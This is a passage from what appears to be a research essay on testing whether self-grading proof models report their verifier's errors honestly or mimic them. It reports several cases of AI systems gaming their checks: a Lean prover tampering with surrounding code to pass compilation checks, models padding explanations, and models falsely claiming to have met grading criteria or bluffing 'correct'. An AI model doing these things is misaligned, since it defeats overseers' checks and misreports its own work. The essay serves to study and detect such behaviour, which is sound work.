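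The same model before its self-grading training can serve as a baseline. DeepSeek added the self-analysis reward in a later stage, so a suitable checkpoint would exist. Both versions should score the same proofs. Comparing only how often each version sides with the verifier would make the later version look better than it is, because the earlier one tended to call everything correct and would therefore agree with the verifier on most of the gaps the verifier missed. Changes on individual proofs are more informative. If 30 of these missed gaps went from reported to unreported during training and only 5 went the other way, chance would be a poor explanation. A general decline in skill would also be a poor explanation if the later version got better at reporting the gaps the verifier catches.

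The tester can also use a second verifier that is about as accurate but makes different mistakes, and that the generator never trained against. Suppose each verifier misjudges 80 proofs, and 30 of these are the same. Then 50 proofs are misjudged only by the training verifier and 50 only by the second. A generator that makes its own judgments should repeat the verifier's error about equally often in each group. If it repeats 35 of the training verifier's 50 errors and 15 of the second verifier's 50, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

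This comparison is less convincing for a generator like DeepSeek's, which began as a copy of its verifier and may have inherited its blind spots. An experiment that takes more compute would train two generators, one against each verifier, from copies of a model that isn't closely related to either verifier. Blind spots in the starting model would affect both generators, so if each one mainly repeated its own verifier's errors, the training must have caused the difference.

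Planted gaps remove most of the uncertainty about t. The tester alters a sound proof so that one step is false, runs the verifier on it many times, and keeps the altered proofs that usually pass. Ospanov and colleagues also planted errors automatically, with a pipeline called TROJAN in which Claude Opus 4.6 inserts errors to match a target grade, then criticises and revises its own work. When experts graded 50 of the resulting proofs, their grades matched the target exactly on 67% and came within one point on 83%. An expert therefore still needs to confirm that a planted error is real and serious.

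The generator writes its proof and then its self-analysis in a single response, so the tester can swap in the altered proof and let the generator continue from there. It would then critique the altered proof as its own. The swap is imperfect because any working earlier in the response would belong to a different proof. The tester should also swap in unaltered proofs by the same authors, in case the generator marks down anything that doesn't read like its own writing.

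Sound proofs that the verifier rejects provide a different kind of evidence, because the generator can agree with the verifier only by faulting a correct step or giving a low score for no reason, not by simply overlooking an error. If it names the same non-existent fault as the verifier, and unrelated models of similar skill rarely do, coincidence is unlikely, though the two may share a misconception. Even if the generator rarely agrees with the verifier on these proofs, it may still copy the verifier's leniency on flawed ones.

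### Asking where the gap is

These comparisons don't show whether the generator can detect a gap that it fails to report, so the tester has to check that separately. In a new conversation, the tester presents the proof as somebody else's work, without mentioning scores, and asks the generator for the first false or unjustified step. The tester then compares the answer with the step that the experts marked.

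The location of an error is much harder to guess than a verdict. A random guess between pass and fail is right half the time, but a random choice among 20 steps is right only 5% of the time. For a similar reason, Kong and colleagues based their verifier's reward on its analysis as well as its verdict.

The question also needs controls. A model that always suspects appeals to symmetry would locate the bad symmetry step in NVIDIA's example, but it would also flag a valid use of symmetry. So the tester should ask the same question about repaired versions of the proofs and subtract the false alarms. If the generator finds nothing, the tester can ask again and reveal that exactly one step is wrong. If the generator then finds the gap, it can recognize the error but wouldn't have found it through its ordinary checking.

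For missed gaps that the generator scored 1, the results would point to different explanations:

| Asked neutrally | Told that a step is wrong | Version before self-grading training | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds the gap | Finds the gap | Reported it in its self-analysis | Concealed knowledge that training produced |
| Finds the gap | Finds the gap | Didn't report it | Concealed knowledge, or a self-analysis written without a proper check |
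| Doesn't find it | Finds the gap | Didn't find it | Too little checking, perhaps because the proof looked like one that would pass |
| Doesn't find it | Doesn't find it | Didn't find it | Shared blind spot |
| Doesn't find it | Doesn't find it | Found it when asked | Training has removed the ability to see the gap |

The first two columns distinguish a shared blind spot from concealed knowledge. A generator with a blind spot gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded, while one that conceals what it knows can point to the gap once its answer no longer resembles a self-score. These explanations apply to rates over many proofs, because on a single proof the generator may find a gap on one attempt and miss it on the next through random sampling alone.

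Success on the separate question doesn't prove that the generator noticed the gap when it wrote its self-analysis. Its working before the final answer can give more direct evidence. If that working contains a counterexample but the self-analysis reports no errors, the generator found the gap and left it out. Failure on the separate question is weaker evidence, because a generator that has learned to withhold such gaps might do so whenever it is asked to check a proof. The tester could fine-tune a copy of the model on a few expert-marked gaps from other problems. If the copy quickly starts to find gaps that the original seemed unable to find, the original probably already had the ability.

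All these measurements are worth repeating at intervals during training, on a fixed set of proofs kept out of the training data. If a generator first conceals gaps and later loses the ability to find them, a single test at the end would show only the lost ability and miss the earlier concealment.

The verifier changes between rounds, so a further check is to use proofs that the old verifier scores correctly and the new one scores incorrectly. A truth-tracker should keep its score on these proofs, whereas a mimic should follow the new verifier. Each of DeepSeek's generators starts from the newest verifier and may already share its errors, so the tester should have the generator score the proofs at both the start and the end of the round. Only a change between the two scores is due to the generator's own training.

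### Can machine-checked proofs replace the experts?

Fatigue doesn't affect the proof assistant Lean, but Lean checks a translation, which can differ from the original prose in what it claims and how it argues. Its verdict may therefore not give t, which has to describe the original prose.

Translating a theorem into Lean can change even its statement. *TaoBench* (2026) restates problems from Terence Tao's analysis textbook using the definitions in MathLib, Lean's main library. Its reviewers found that some statements differed slightly from the originals because the textbook and the library define certain notions differently. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the Chinese company Meituan's report on its Lean-proving model of the same name, acknowledges that automatic translation occasionally alters a problem's meaning. Meituan's team used another language model to filter out the altered statements.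 A test that relied on such a filter would again depend on a model's judgment, although comparing two statements is much easier than checking a long proof.

Translation is more likely to change the argument than the statement. Lean requires a justification for every step, so a translator who comes to a gap has to fill it or stop. A capable model may fill it without comment. The Lean proof would show that the theorem is true and the gap was repairable, but the prose proof would still deserve a fail. This would change t from 0 to 1 on exactly the missed gaps the test is meant to find, and a generator that honestly reported them would appear to be wrong.

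A failure to formalise a proof is only weak evidence that the proof has a gap, because the system may just not be good enough. The LongCat model proved 41.5% of the undergraduate competition problems in PutnamBench, with at most 118 attempts at each, and Seed-Prover 1.5, a closed system, has a reported score of 87.9%.

The check itself can also have loopholes. During the LongCat model's reinforcement learning, its pass rate on training problems suddenly surged at around step 80. Meituan's team found that their check confirmed only that the Lean code compiled and that the target theorem still had the right definition. The model was free to edit everything around the theorem, including imports and helper definitions, and had learned to cheat through these edits. The team wrote a stricter check that parses the code and looks for such tampering, then resumed training from step 80. They compared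 the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

| Check | Exploiting model, step 100 | Retrained model, step 96 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| No tampering found in the surrounding code | 286 | 499 |

More than 70% of the exploiting model's apparent successes failed the stricter check. The retrained model appeared to do much worse under the old checks but produced 74% more valid proofs. Even so, 203 of its 702 apparent successes failed the stricter check.

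A generator trained only on prose is not rewarded for making Lean accept invalid proofs, but the model that translates its proofs into Lean may have learned to do this in its own training. The tester would therefore have to fix the surrounding code in advance and let the translator write only the proof.

Lean is more useful for refuting a single step than for certifying a whole proof. If a person confirms that the Lean version of a lemma is faithful to the prose proof, a compiled counterexample proves the lemma false. Nobody has to translate the rest of the argument, so nobody can repair it in the process. If the proof's conclusion depends on that lemma, t is 0 even if the verifier and several experts passed the proof.

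## What do the published results of proof models show?

A test for mimicry needs three scores for each proof: the verifier's, the generator's own and an expert's. Shao and colleagues tested DeepSeekMath-V2 on 206 problems, but their paper has no table that sets the generator's self-scores beside expert grades. The grader also changes from one test to the next:

| Test | Problems | Grader | Proofs that received a grade |
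| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house problems | 91 | DeepSeek's final verifier, majority of 8 readings | Eight single attempts per problem |
| 2024 IMO Shortlist | 31 | DeepSeek's final verifier, majority of 32 readings | The last version from each of 32 attempts |
| IMO 2025, CMO 2024 and Putnam 2024 | 24 | Mathematical experts | The top proofs from a long search |
| IMO-ProofBench | 60 | DeepSeek's experts | The top proofs from a long search |

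The in-house problems are about as hard as those in China's national high-school league. The shortlist contains the problems a committee considered for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The CMO is China's national olympiad, the Putnam is a North American competition for undergraduates, and IMO-ProofBench is a set of olympiad-style problems from Google DeepMind.

### Grades from DeepSeek's own verifier

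On the in-house problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics. The comparison isn't neutral, because DeepSeek had trained its generator to earn high scores from this line of verifiers, and the other two models had no such training. The lead is probably real, since DeepSeek's model also did well when experts graded its proofs, but some of the lead on these 91 problems may come from a style of proof that suits the verifier.

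In each attempt in the shortlist study, the generator wrote a proof with a self-analysis, then revised both until it gave its proof a 1 or had written eight versions. The verifier's average score for the final versions rose as the team allowed more revisions. The team also picked the proof with the highest self-score from the 32 attempts at each problem, and these proofs scored well above the average. Shao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the generator "can reliably differentiate between high-quality and flawed proofs".

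The generator had evidently learned something about which proofs the verifier accepts. If it had still rated nearly all its proofs correct, as it did before the self-analysis reward, choosing by self-score would have been close to choosing at random, and the chosen proofs would have scored about the same as the rest.

A mimic would have learned that too. Take an easier problem for which 8 of the 32 proofs are sound, 8 have a gap that the verifier misses and 16 have a gap that it catches, and a harder problem for which none is sound, 8 have a missed gap and 24 a caught one. A perfect truth-tracker gives a 1 only to sound proofs, and a perfect mimic gives a 1 to every proof that the verifier will pass. If each picks at random among its top-scoring proofs, the average scores are:

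| | Easier problem | Harder problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier's average for all 32 proofs | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Verifier's score for the truth-tracker's pick | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Verifier's score for the mimic's pick | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct score for the truth-tracker's pick | 1.00 | 0 |
| Correct score for the mimic's pick | 0.50 | 0 |

The mimic looks better than the truth-tracker by the shortlist study's measure. On the harder problem, the truth-tracker gives every proof a 0 and so has no basis for choosing one, while the mimic finds one of the eight flawed proofs that the verifier will pass.

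The improvement from revision is ambiguous for the same reason. An attempt ends when the generator gives itself a 1, so a mimic would stop as soon as its proof was likely to pass. Many of the revisions were presumably real repairs, because the verifier catches many errors and the generator can fix some of them. Expert grades for the 31 chosen proofs would have made it much easier to estimate how many.

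### Grades from experts

For the contests, the team ran a much longer search, using the final generator both to write and to grade proofs. The search began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 gradings of each proof. In every round, the team kept the 64 proofs with the best average grade and paired each with 8 of its gradings, preferably ones that reported a flaw. The generator then wrote a revision from each pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The search ended after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 gradings. Experts then assessed the highest-scoring proofs.

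DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025. It solved four of six at CMO 2024 and earned partial credit on another, for 73.8% of the marks. On the Putnam, it solved 11 of 12 problems completely and the other with minor errors, scoring 118 out of 120 points. The best human score that year was 90. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* reports scores of 99.0% on the basic half of IMO-ProofBench and 61.9% on the advanced half.

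The experts' grades are much better evidence of mathematical ability than the verifier's, but they measure only the final proof from each search. For 20 of the 24 contest problems, both the experts and the model's own gradings accepted that proof in full, so those problems can't distinguish a truth-tracker from a mimic. The search could also go through more than 8,000 proofs of one problem, and experts saw a flawed proof that the model had wrongly passed only if it ranked first at the end.

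The search also differs from the self-scores in that the model graded each proof in a separate pass, as a verifier would, without the working that had produced it. The model gives a self-score at the end of the response in which it wrote the proof, and training rewarded that score for agreement. A model could grade accurately in the separate pass and still overclaim in its self-analysis.

Shao and colleagues also don't say whether these experts provided any of the scores used to train the verifier. If they did, the grading wouldn't be fully held out.

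### How strong is the case for truth-tracking?

The paper makes several claims that bear more directly on whether the model assesses its proofs honestly. Most of them come without a rate:

| Claim | Numbers that accompany it |
| --- | --- |
| Problems that the model fully solved passed all 64 gradings | 20 solved contest problems |
| On problems it didn't fully solve, the generator typically identifies the genuine issues | None |
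| When the generator runs out of room on a hard problem, it recognises that its proof is invalid | None |
| Automatic labels aligned well with expert judgments | None |
| Self-scores separate good proofs from flawed ones | The verifier's scores on 31 problems |

The 64 gradings are the strongest part of this evidence. The search produces hundreds of revisions per round and keeps those that pass, which puts strong pressure on the grader. If 512 revisions all had a gap that the model misses 95% of the time, about 19 would be expected to pass all 64 gradings. So if such gaps had been common in the model's contest proofs, the search should often have ended on a flawed proof, and the experts should have rejected many of the final proofs. They gave full marks on 20 of 24 problems. Flawed proofs that pass every grading therefore don't seem to crowd out sound ones, at least on problems the model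 can solve.

A user of the model needs to know how often a proof that passes all 64 gradings is sound, but the claim is only that the proofs on solved problems passed. Working out how often passing proofs are sound also requires knowing how many of the final proofs on unsolved problems passed, and "typically" allows for a few. The contests include only four unsolved problems, so even if none of those four proofs passed, the false pass rate could still be about one half.

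Mimicry would also matter most on unsolved problems, because a generator gains little by misreporting a sound proof. The claim that the generator identifies genuine issues in its attempts at these problems is therefore encouraging, and it is evidence that the model doesn't always praise its own work. It would be evidence against mimicry only if the verifier had missed those issues, and the two models are so closely related that both could probably find most of them.

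DeepSeek could have tested this with little extra work, because experts had already graded the model's proofs on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench. The model lost 38% of the marks there, equivalent to about 11 whole problems. Listing the self-score and the verifier's score next to each expert grade would have given a small first sample of the disagreement set.

### QED-Nano and its human inspection

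Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, describe a proof model with 4 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeekMath-V2's 685 billion. They first fine-tuned it to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, then used reinforcement learning with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader. The grader scored each proof from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written in advance for that problem. The reward didn't include a self-score.

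The team looked for signs that the model was gaming its grader. An experienced evaluator from the team read a sample of proofs and compared their own judgment with that of Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the final tests. The published notes cover 14 problems, with one attempt at each by the model alone and one by the model with a search. The team found no clear evidence of reward hacking against Gemini 3 Pro.

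This check is useful but small. The notes describe the judge or its marking scheme as too generous on nine of the 28 attempts, and never as too harsh. Most of these differences were a point or two. The one large difference was on a proof for the second problem of IMO 2025, a geometry problem that the model tried to solve with pages of algebra. The proof used the letter D for a point, redefined it as a certain sum, and later treated D squared as equal to the same sum. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, gave the proof 7 out of 7, and the evaluator gave it 0. Of the 15 attempts to which the evaluator gave 2 points or fewer, this was the only one that got full marks from the judge. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 30%.

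Qu and colleagues don't regard that proof as deliberate reward hacking, because other models often tried similar approaches to the problem. They seem right about intent, but training can reinforce long calculations that are hard to check even without any intent by the model. Comparing proofs from before and after reinforcement learning would be a better test of whether training did so.

The evaluator also knew the LLM judge's opinion. On another long geometry proof, they wrote that, given its complexity, they would "simply trust the LLM judge that it is correct", so the human grade for that proof only repeats the judge's grade. Human grades are most needed on long proofs that people are reluctant to check.

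A more basic limit is that the inspection compared the evaluator with Gemini 3 Pro, while QED-Nano had trained against GPT-OSS-20B. If QED-Nano had learned a trick that worked only on GPT-OSS-20B, both Gemini and the evaluator would have marked the resulting proofs down, so their agreement wouldn't have revealed the trick. The test scores provide some evidence against this. Reinforcement learning raised QED-Nano's score on one proof benchmark from 33.3% to 44.9% under Gemini's grading, which a trick specific to GPT-OSS-20B wouldn't explain. On IMO-ProofBench, however, the score rose only from 39.5% to 40.0%.

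### How well did the training grader agree with humans?

Before training, Qu and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's grades with those of human graders on 438 solutions to 22 competition problems. For each problem, they subtracted each grader's average grade from that grader's individual grades, leaving only the differences between solutions. The model's adjusted grades differed from the human ones by an average of 1.21 points with the best of five prompts, and by 1.36 to 1.57 points with the others.

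They ran a second comparison on 60 of their own training problems, using Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the reference. GPT-OSS-20B had an average error of 1.19 points, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B was barely better at 1.16. Adding a reference solution made the graders slightly worse. This comparison measures agreement with Gemini, so a grader that misses a gap in a proof is still counted as correct if Gemini missed it too.

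Subtracting the average makes sense for choosing a training grader, because the training algorithm also subtracts it, so a grader that overscores every attempt by the same amount does no harm. But the subtraction hides a kind of error that matters for mimicry. If every solution to a problem has the same gap and the grader passes them all, the measured error is zero.

The solutions in both comparisons also came from models that hadn't trained against GPT-OSS-20B. Training then rewarded QED-Nano for whatever GPT-OSS-20B scored highly, so the agreement may have been worse on the proofs QED-Nano wrote afterwards. Repeating the human comparison on those proofs would have tested this.

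### What happens when self-evaluation chooses the proof?

QED-Nano's reward didn't include self-scores, but its searches used self-evaluation. In the version that the evaluator inspected, which follows DeepSeek's design, the model grades each of its proofs several times, revises the best ones, and returns the proof with the highest average grade. The human grades are therefore a small test of letting a model choose a proof by its own grading.

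By the evaluator's grades, the search improved the result on seven of the 14 problems, left it unchanged on five and made it worse on two. The total rose from 32 points to 55 out of a possible 98. The search used about 17 times as many tokens as a single attempt on IMO-ProofBench, so some of the gain comes from making more attempts.

One of the two failures was the geometry proof with the confused D. The other was a proof of an inequality that applied Jensen's inequality to the inverse hyperbolic tangent. This requires the function to be convex between −1 and 1, but it isn't convex for negative values. The second derivative would have revealed this, but the proof presented the first derivative, which is positive throughout the range, as the second. The evaluator called this "quite sneaky" and thought the verifier should have caught it, apparently meaning the model's own checks in the search.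 On both problems, the model's single attempt had earned 6 out of 7, and the search returned a proof worth 0.

A simpler explanation for the false derivative than concealment is that QED-Nano made an error and then overlooked it, as DeepSeek's generator presumably also does at times. QED-Nano wasn't rewarded for giving itself a score that matched a grader's, so a self-analysis reward can't have directly caused the mistake. The model may, however, have copied some habits from DeepSeekMath-V2, whose proofs it had imitated.

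Qu and colleagues also ran the search on problems with a known final answer, where no grader has to judge the proof. It lowered QED-Nano's accuracy from 66.3% to 58.3%. They attribute the drop to the prompts, which tell the model to reject solutions that skip details, so it replaced some correct answers with wrong ones that looked more rigorous. With GPT-OSS-20B, the same search raised accuracy from 61.5% to 69.8%. So choosing by self-evaluation can make a model less accurate even when no outside grader is involved, though DeepSeek designed these prompts for proofs.

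### Later systems

DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale shares DeepSeekMath-V2's reward method, so everything above about what the reward favours also applies to it. The official grades for NVIDIA's system at the 2026 olympiad are good evidence about its proofs but not about the effect of rewarding self-scores, because NVIDIA gave the self-analysis no weight.

Kong and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded their verifier for agreeing with experts, so it gained nothing by copying another model's mistakes. With eight readings per proof, it reached an F1 score of 82.1 on a held-out set, well ahead of GPT-5.5, but there is no comparable figure for DeepSeek's self-scores.

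An outside group could test whether DeepSeekMath-V2 tracks the truth or mimics its grader, because DeepSeek released the model. Single attempts would suit this test better than the winners of a long search, since they contain more errors. When Qu and colleagues ran the model three times on IMO-ProofBench without a search, Gemini 3 Pro gave it 57.9% of the marks. Three runs on 60 problems make 180 proofs. If the verifier were wrong on 8% of them, experts would disagree with it on about 14 proofs. That would be enough to tell a near-perfect mimic from a near-perfect truth-tracker, but too few to measure anything in between with much precision.

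## What happens in experiments where the truth is known?

On many tasks, a program or an answer key can give the true score of every answer. Researchers can then train a model under a flawed supervisor and count how often it repeats the supervisor's errors. None of the experiments below trained a model to score its own written proofs, so each one's relevance to proof training depends on how similar its set-up is.

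### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model that learns from a weak one merely imitates it. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels and had it label new examples, on which it made some mistakes. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained the large model on true labels. The tasks were 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles and an internal dataset for ChatGPT's reward model.

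The main measure was the share of the performance gap between the supervisor and a large model trained on true labels that the student recovered. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the large model trained on true labels is right 90% of the time, a student that is right 75% of the time has recovered half of the gap. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would recover none of it. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supplied the labels. Students copied some of their supervisors' errors, but larger students copied fewer. Students recovered much less of the gap on the reward-model data.

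Adding a confidence loss to the training objective raised the recovered share on the language tasks to nearly 80%, but no method worked in every setting. This loss rewards the student for confident predictions, which lets it override labels that conflict with them. A similar term in proof training would let a generator keep its self-score when the verifier's score differs. That would help only if the generator's confident judgments were usually right. It could have reinforced overclaiming in DeepSeek's early generator.

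Burns and colleagues warned that imitation may have been unusually easy to avoid in their experiments, because a strong model may not have learned the features that predict a weak model's mistakes. In a synthetic test, students copied errors more when the errors were easy to simulate. DeepSeek's generator is a copy of its verifier, so it has the features that predict the verifier's mistakes from the start. This makes its training less favourable to truth than these experiments were.

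Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out mathematically which errors a student inherits. Their student makes predictions by combining a fixed set of features, and training minimises its squared error on the supervisor's labels. In the simplest case, the student's average squared error is:

student's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

Here e is the supervisor's error, Pe is the part of it that the student's features can express, and A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. The student inherits all of Pe and filters out the rest of e. Equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce students with very different errors. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

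If this result carried over to proof models, a generator that shares its verifier's weights would inherit nearly all of the verifier's errors, because it can express them. But the theory doesn't cover reinforcement learning or training that changes the features. It also seems to conflict with the finding that larger students copied fewer errors, since a larger model can express more of them. One possible explanation is that the student in the theory has unlimited labels and so fits every error it can, while a large model fine-tuned on a limited dataset may learn the true pattern before the exceptions.

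Li and Cai also prove that unlimited unlabelled examples may not reveal whether a student is better or worse than its supervisor. They construct two cases with the same inputs, supervisors and students, where only the truth differs. One student's error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in the first case and 3 lower in the second. Similarly, Moya, Thornley and Lin find that a verifier's scores alone can't guarantee that accepted errors will be detected. Some true labels are needed. The number needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, and doesn't grow with the size of the student's representation.

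### When the verifier checks only part of the answer

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model with a deliberately incomplete verifier. Each prompt gives a rule that replaces the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and the model applies it to a sequence of six digits. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, the sequence 112212 becomes 121221211221. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. The prompt also contains a hint that has the correct last two digits but a mistake earlier, so a model that copies the hint gets full reward for a wrong answer.

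The model, Qwen2-0.5B, had already learned from a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. It then had 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, with 16 answers in each round. In some runs, the training also used audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct. Averaged over five runs, the results on test prompts were:

| | Accepted by the verifier | Correct |
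| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| After training without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| After training, every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| After training, half of accepted answers audited | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| After training, a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Correct answers and copied hints earned the same reward, so the reward itself didn't favour copying. Moya and colleagues explain the shift with a condition for when the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q, grows:

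(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

Here g, h and n are the average directions of parameter change that make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, respectively, more likely. The first term is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common.

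The starting share of errors therefore matters. In a simpler simulation, the researchers fixed the initial acceptance rate at two thirds and varied the starting value of q. Correctness rose throughout training when q started at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. In the digit task, q started at 56%. These cut-offs depend on the simulation's details and don't transfer to proofs, but the results suggest that training is safer where most accepted proofs are sound than on very hard problems, where more of the accepted proofs may be flawed.

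The correction estimates which change to the parameters would make the audited errors more likely, removes any part of that change that would affect the acceptance rate, and then moves the model in the opposite direction. A version without the removal step reached similar correctness but took longer.

When a quarter of accepted answers were audited, a run needed only 72 audits on average. Under DeepSeek's formula, a small sample of expert grades would make honesty earn more reward only if those grades were weighted much more heavily. The correction gives audits that weight by scaling up each audited error to make up for the unaudited ones, and its step is at least as large as the step from the verifier's reward.

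At about 45 minutes per proof, 72 expert grades would take 54 hours, which is feasible for a developer. But proofs would probably need many more grades. The digit task was built around a single shortcut, so a few audits can expose most of the errors. With proofs, an audit that catches a false symmetry claim may do little to discourage proofs that omit a case. The digit task's audits were also always right, and the model could already solve the task, whereas a proof generator may be unable to replace a flawed proof with a sound one.

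### Which verifier errors do the most damage?

The digit verifier erred only by accepting bad answers, never by rejecting good ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of error on one task, in which a model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked an action. Each decision depends on up to ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute exactly which features determined each decision.

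An explanation's true score, which the team calls faithfulness, combines the share of cited features that mattered with how completely the explanation covers a set of features that would settle the decision. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps under each flawed verifier. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731 on held-out policies. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

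| What the verifier did | True score after training |
| --- | --- |
| Scored explanations exactly | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checked only that the cited features were enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checked coverage but ignored irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Checked only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Misread 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misread 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
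| Misread 30% of features at random | 0.641 |
| Used a copy of the policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confused closely related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Had a language model identify the cited features | 0.865 |

The verifier that checked only whether the cited features were enough could not penalise unnecessary ones. The model learned to cite more features, and one explanation from late in training cited eight when three were enough to determine the decision. In the first run, the verifier's score ended at 0.940, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The verifier that checked only coverage led to the same behaviour.

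Random errors in the verifier gave the model no consistent trick to learn, but at the higher noise levels training left the model worse than it started. The noisy verifier's scores were also too low on average. A verifier that misreads each of ten features 15% of the time gets at least one wrong in about 80% of explanations, so the noise was heavier than the error rate makes it sound.

The verifier with a missing rule also scored explanations much too low, but it did no measurable harm. It still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and the training algorithm learns by comparing answers within a group. For a proof verifier, too, generally scoring proofs too low matters less than passing a flawed proof while failing a sound one.

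The language-model judge, Claude Haiku, at first looked too generous, and the team informally expected the model to exploit it. The model didn't, and a check the team ran on the judge after training suggests why. Given pairs of explanations, the judge preferred the worse one only about 9% of the time, and its scores were slightly too low on average. This result comes from a single run, and the judge's task was easier than a proof verifier's, since it only had to identify which features an explanation cited.

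The team summarised its results in a formula that predicts the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with training under the exact verifier:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and u is the share of training steps in which a group's rewards differ enough for the model to learn from them. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored too low. By this estimate, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage when the same amount of misranking reached the model.

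These results replicated only in part. The team repeated the experiments with different software, two base models and several other settings. Padding did damage in all ten new runs, and in seven of them the damage was clearly above the statistical noise. But it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Adapter size, numerical precision and longer training did not explain the difference. The new ratio between generous and harsh verifiers was 3.2, with an uncertainty interval from 1.0 to 10.5. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that overly generous verifiers are more dangerous than overly harsh ones, but how much more is unknown.

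The padded explanations also show how an average can hide exploitation. When the team tested its models on real public policies that the models had never seen, the padding model tied for the lowest precision but had the highest combined score, because it cited almost every feature that mattered.

### Claims of correctness that earn reward

A generator that writes a self-analysis could claim to have done work that it hasn't, rather than pad its answer with irrelevant content. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw such false claims in *OPD Before RL*, where a language model, Qwen3-32B, scored answers to science questions against a list of criteria.

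They prepared their models in two ways before reinforcement learning. In the first, a larger teacher model was given the criteria and told to maximise its score, and the student learned to imitate its complete answers. In the second, the student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Both students then trained against the same judge.

The first student increasingly claimed to have met the criteria. One task was to derive a probability distribution from physics. The first student described the derivation, stated that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria, and got a perfect score. The other student supplied actual formulas and scored 0.648.

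After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first student's answers for such claims, compared with 1.7% of the second's. The team had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone:

| Preparation | Original score | After regrading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating the teacher's complete answers | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Matching the teacher's word probabilities | 0.894 | 0.889 |

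The first student's flagged answers lost an average of about 0.57 each. The regraded scores only approximate the truth, because they come from the same judge under stricter instructions. In the main comparison, where GPT-4o-mini had to quote evidence from each answer, the two methods' scores were much closer, at 0.815 and 0.829 for students with 7 billion parameters. So the collapse in the table may not be typical of every version of the first method.

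Wang and colleagues suggest that the first student picked up these claims from the teacher's answers and that reinforcement learning then strengthened them. This fits the finding in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a model has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it. Proof models that learn to write self-evaluations by imitating another model, as one version of NVIDIA's system did, could pick up such claims in the same way. DeepSeek's verifier is partly protected because it scores the proof without seeing the generator's self-analysis, but a confident claim in the proof itself can still affect it.

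### When bluffing pays

Calling a proof correct is easy, but reporting a gap requires evidence that the verifier will accept. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies rewards with this imbalance. In one of its tasks, the model sees a Python function and answers either that it is correct or that it has a bug. Answering that it is correct always earns a reward of b, even if the function has a bug. Answering that it has a bug earns r, but only if the model also gives an input on which the function fails.

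If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, the average reward for honesty about a buggy function is pr, so honesty should persist when pr/b is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction on programs, logic problems and grade-school mathematics, where the bluff was to answer "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as honest answers in at most 20% of the relevant cases. Most collapses happened at ratios well below 1, and some runs just below 1 recovered.

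The same comparison applies to DeepSeek's formula. Suppose the verifier passes a flawed proof with probability m, and an accurate report of the gap gets an average rating of c from the meta-verifier. The ratio between the rewards for honesty and for bluffing is then:

(1 − m) × c / m

If the verifier passes a proof 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.25 even if the meta-verifier accepts every accurate report. That is far below any ratio at which honest reporting persisted in the experiments. If the verifier passes the proof 40% of the time and c is 0.6, the ratio is 0.9, which is close enough to 1 for the outcome to depend on how training goes.

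In the logic task, the model has to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. It can bluff by claiming, without a valid proof, that the statement follows, or it can answer honestly that it doesn't and list everything that does. A program checks the list. As a control, some runs rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's initial success rate, whether or not the list was right.

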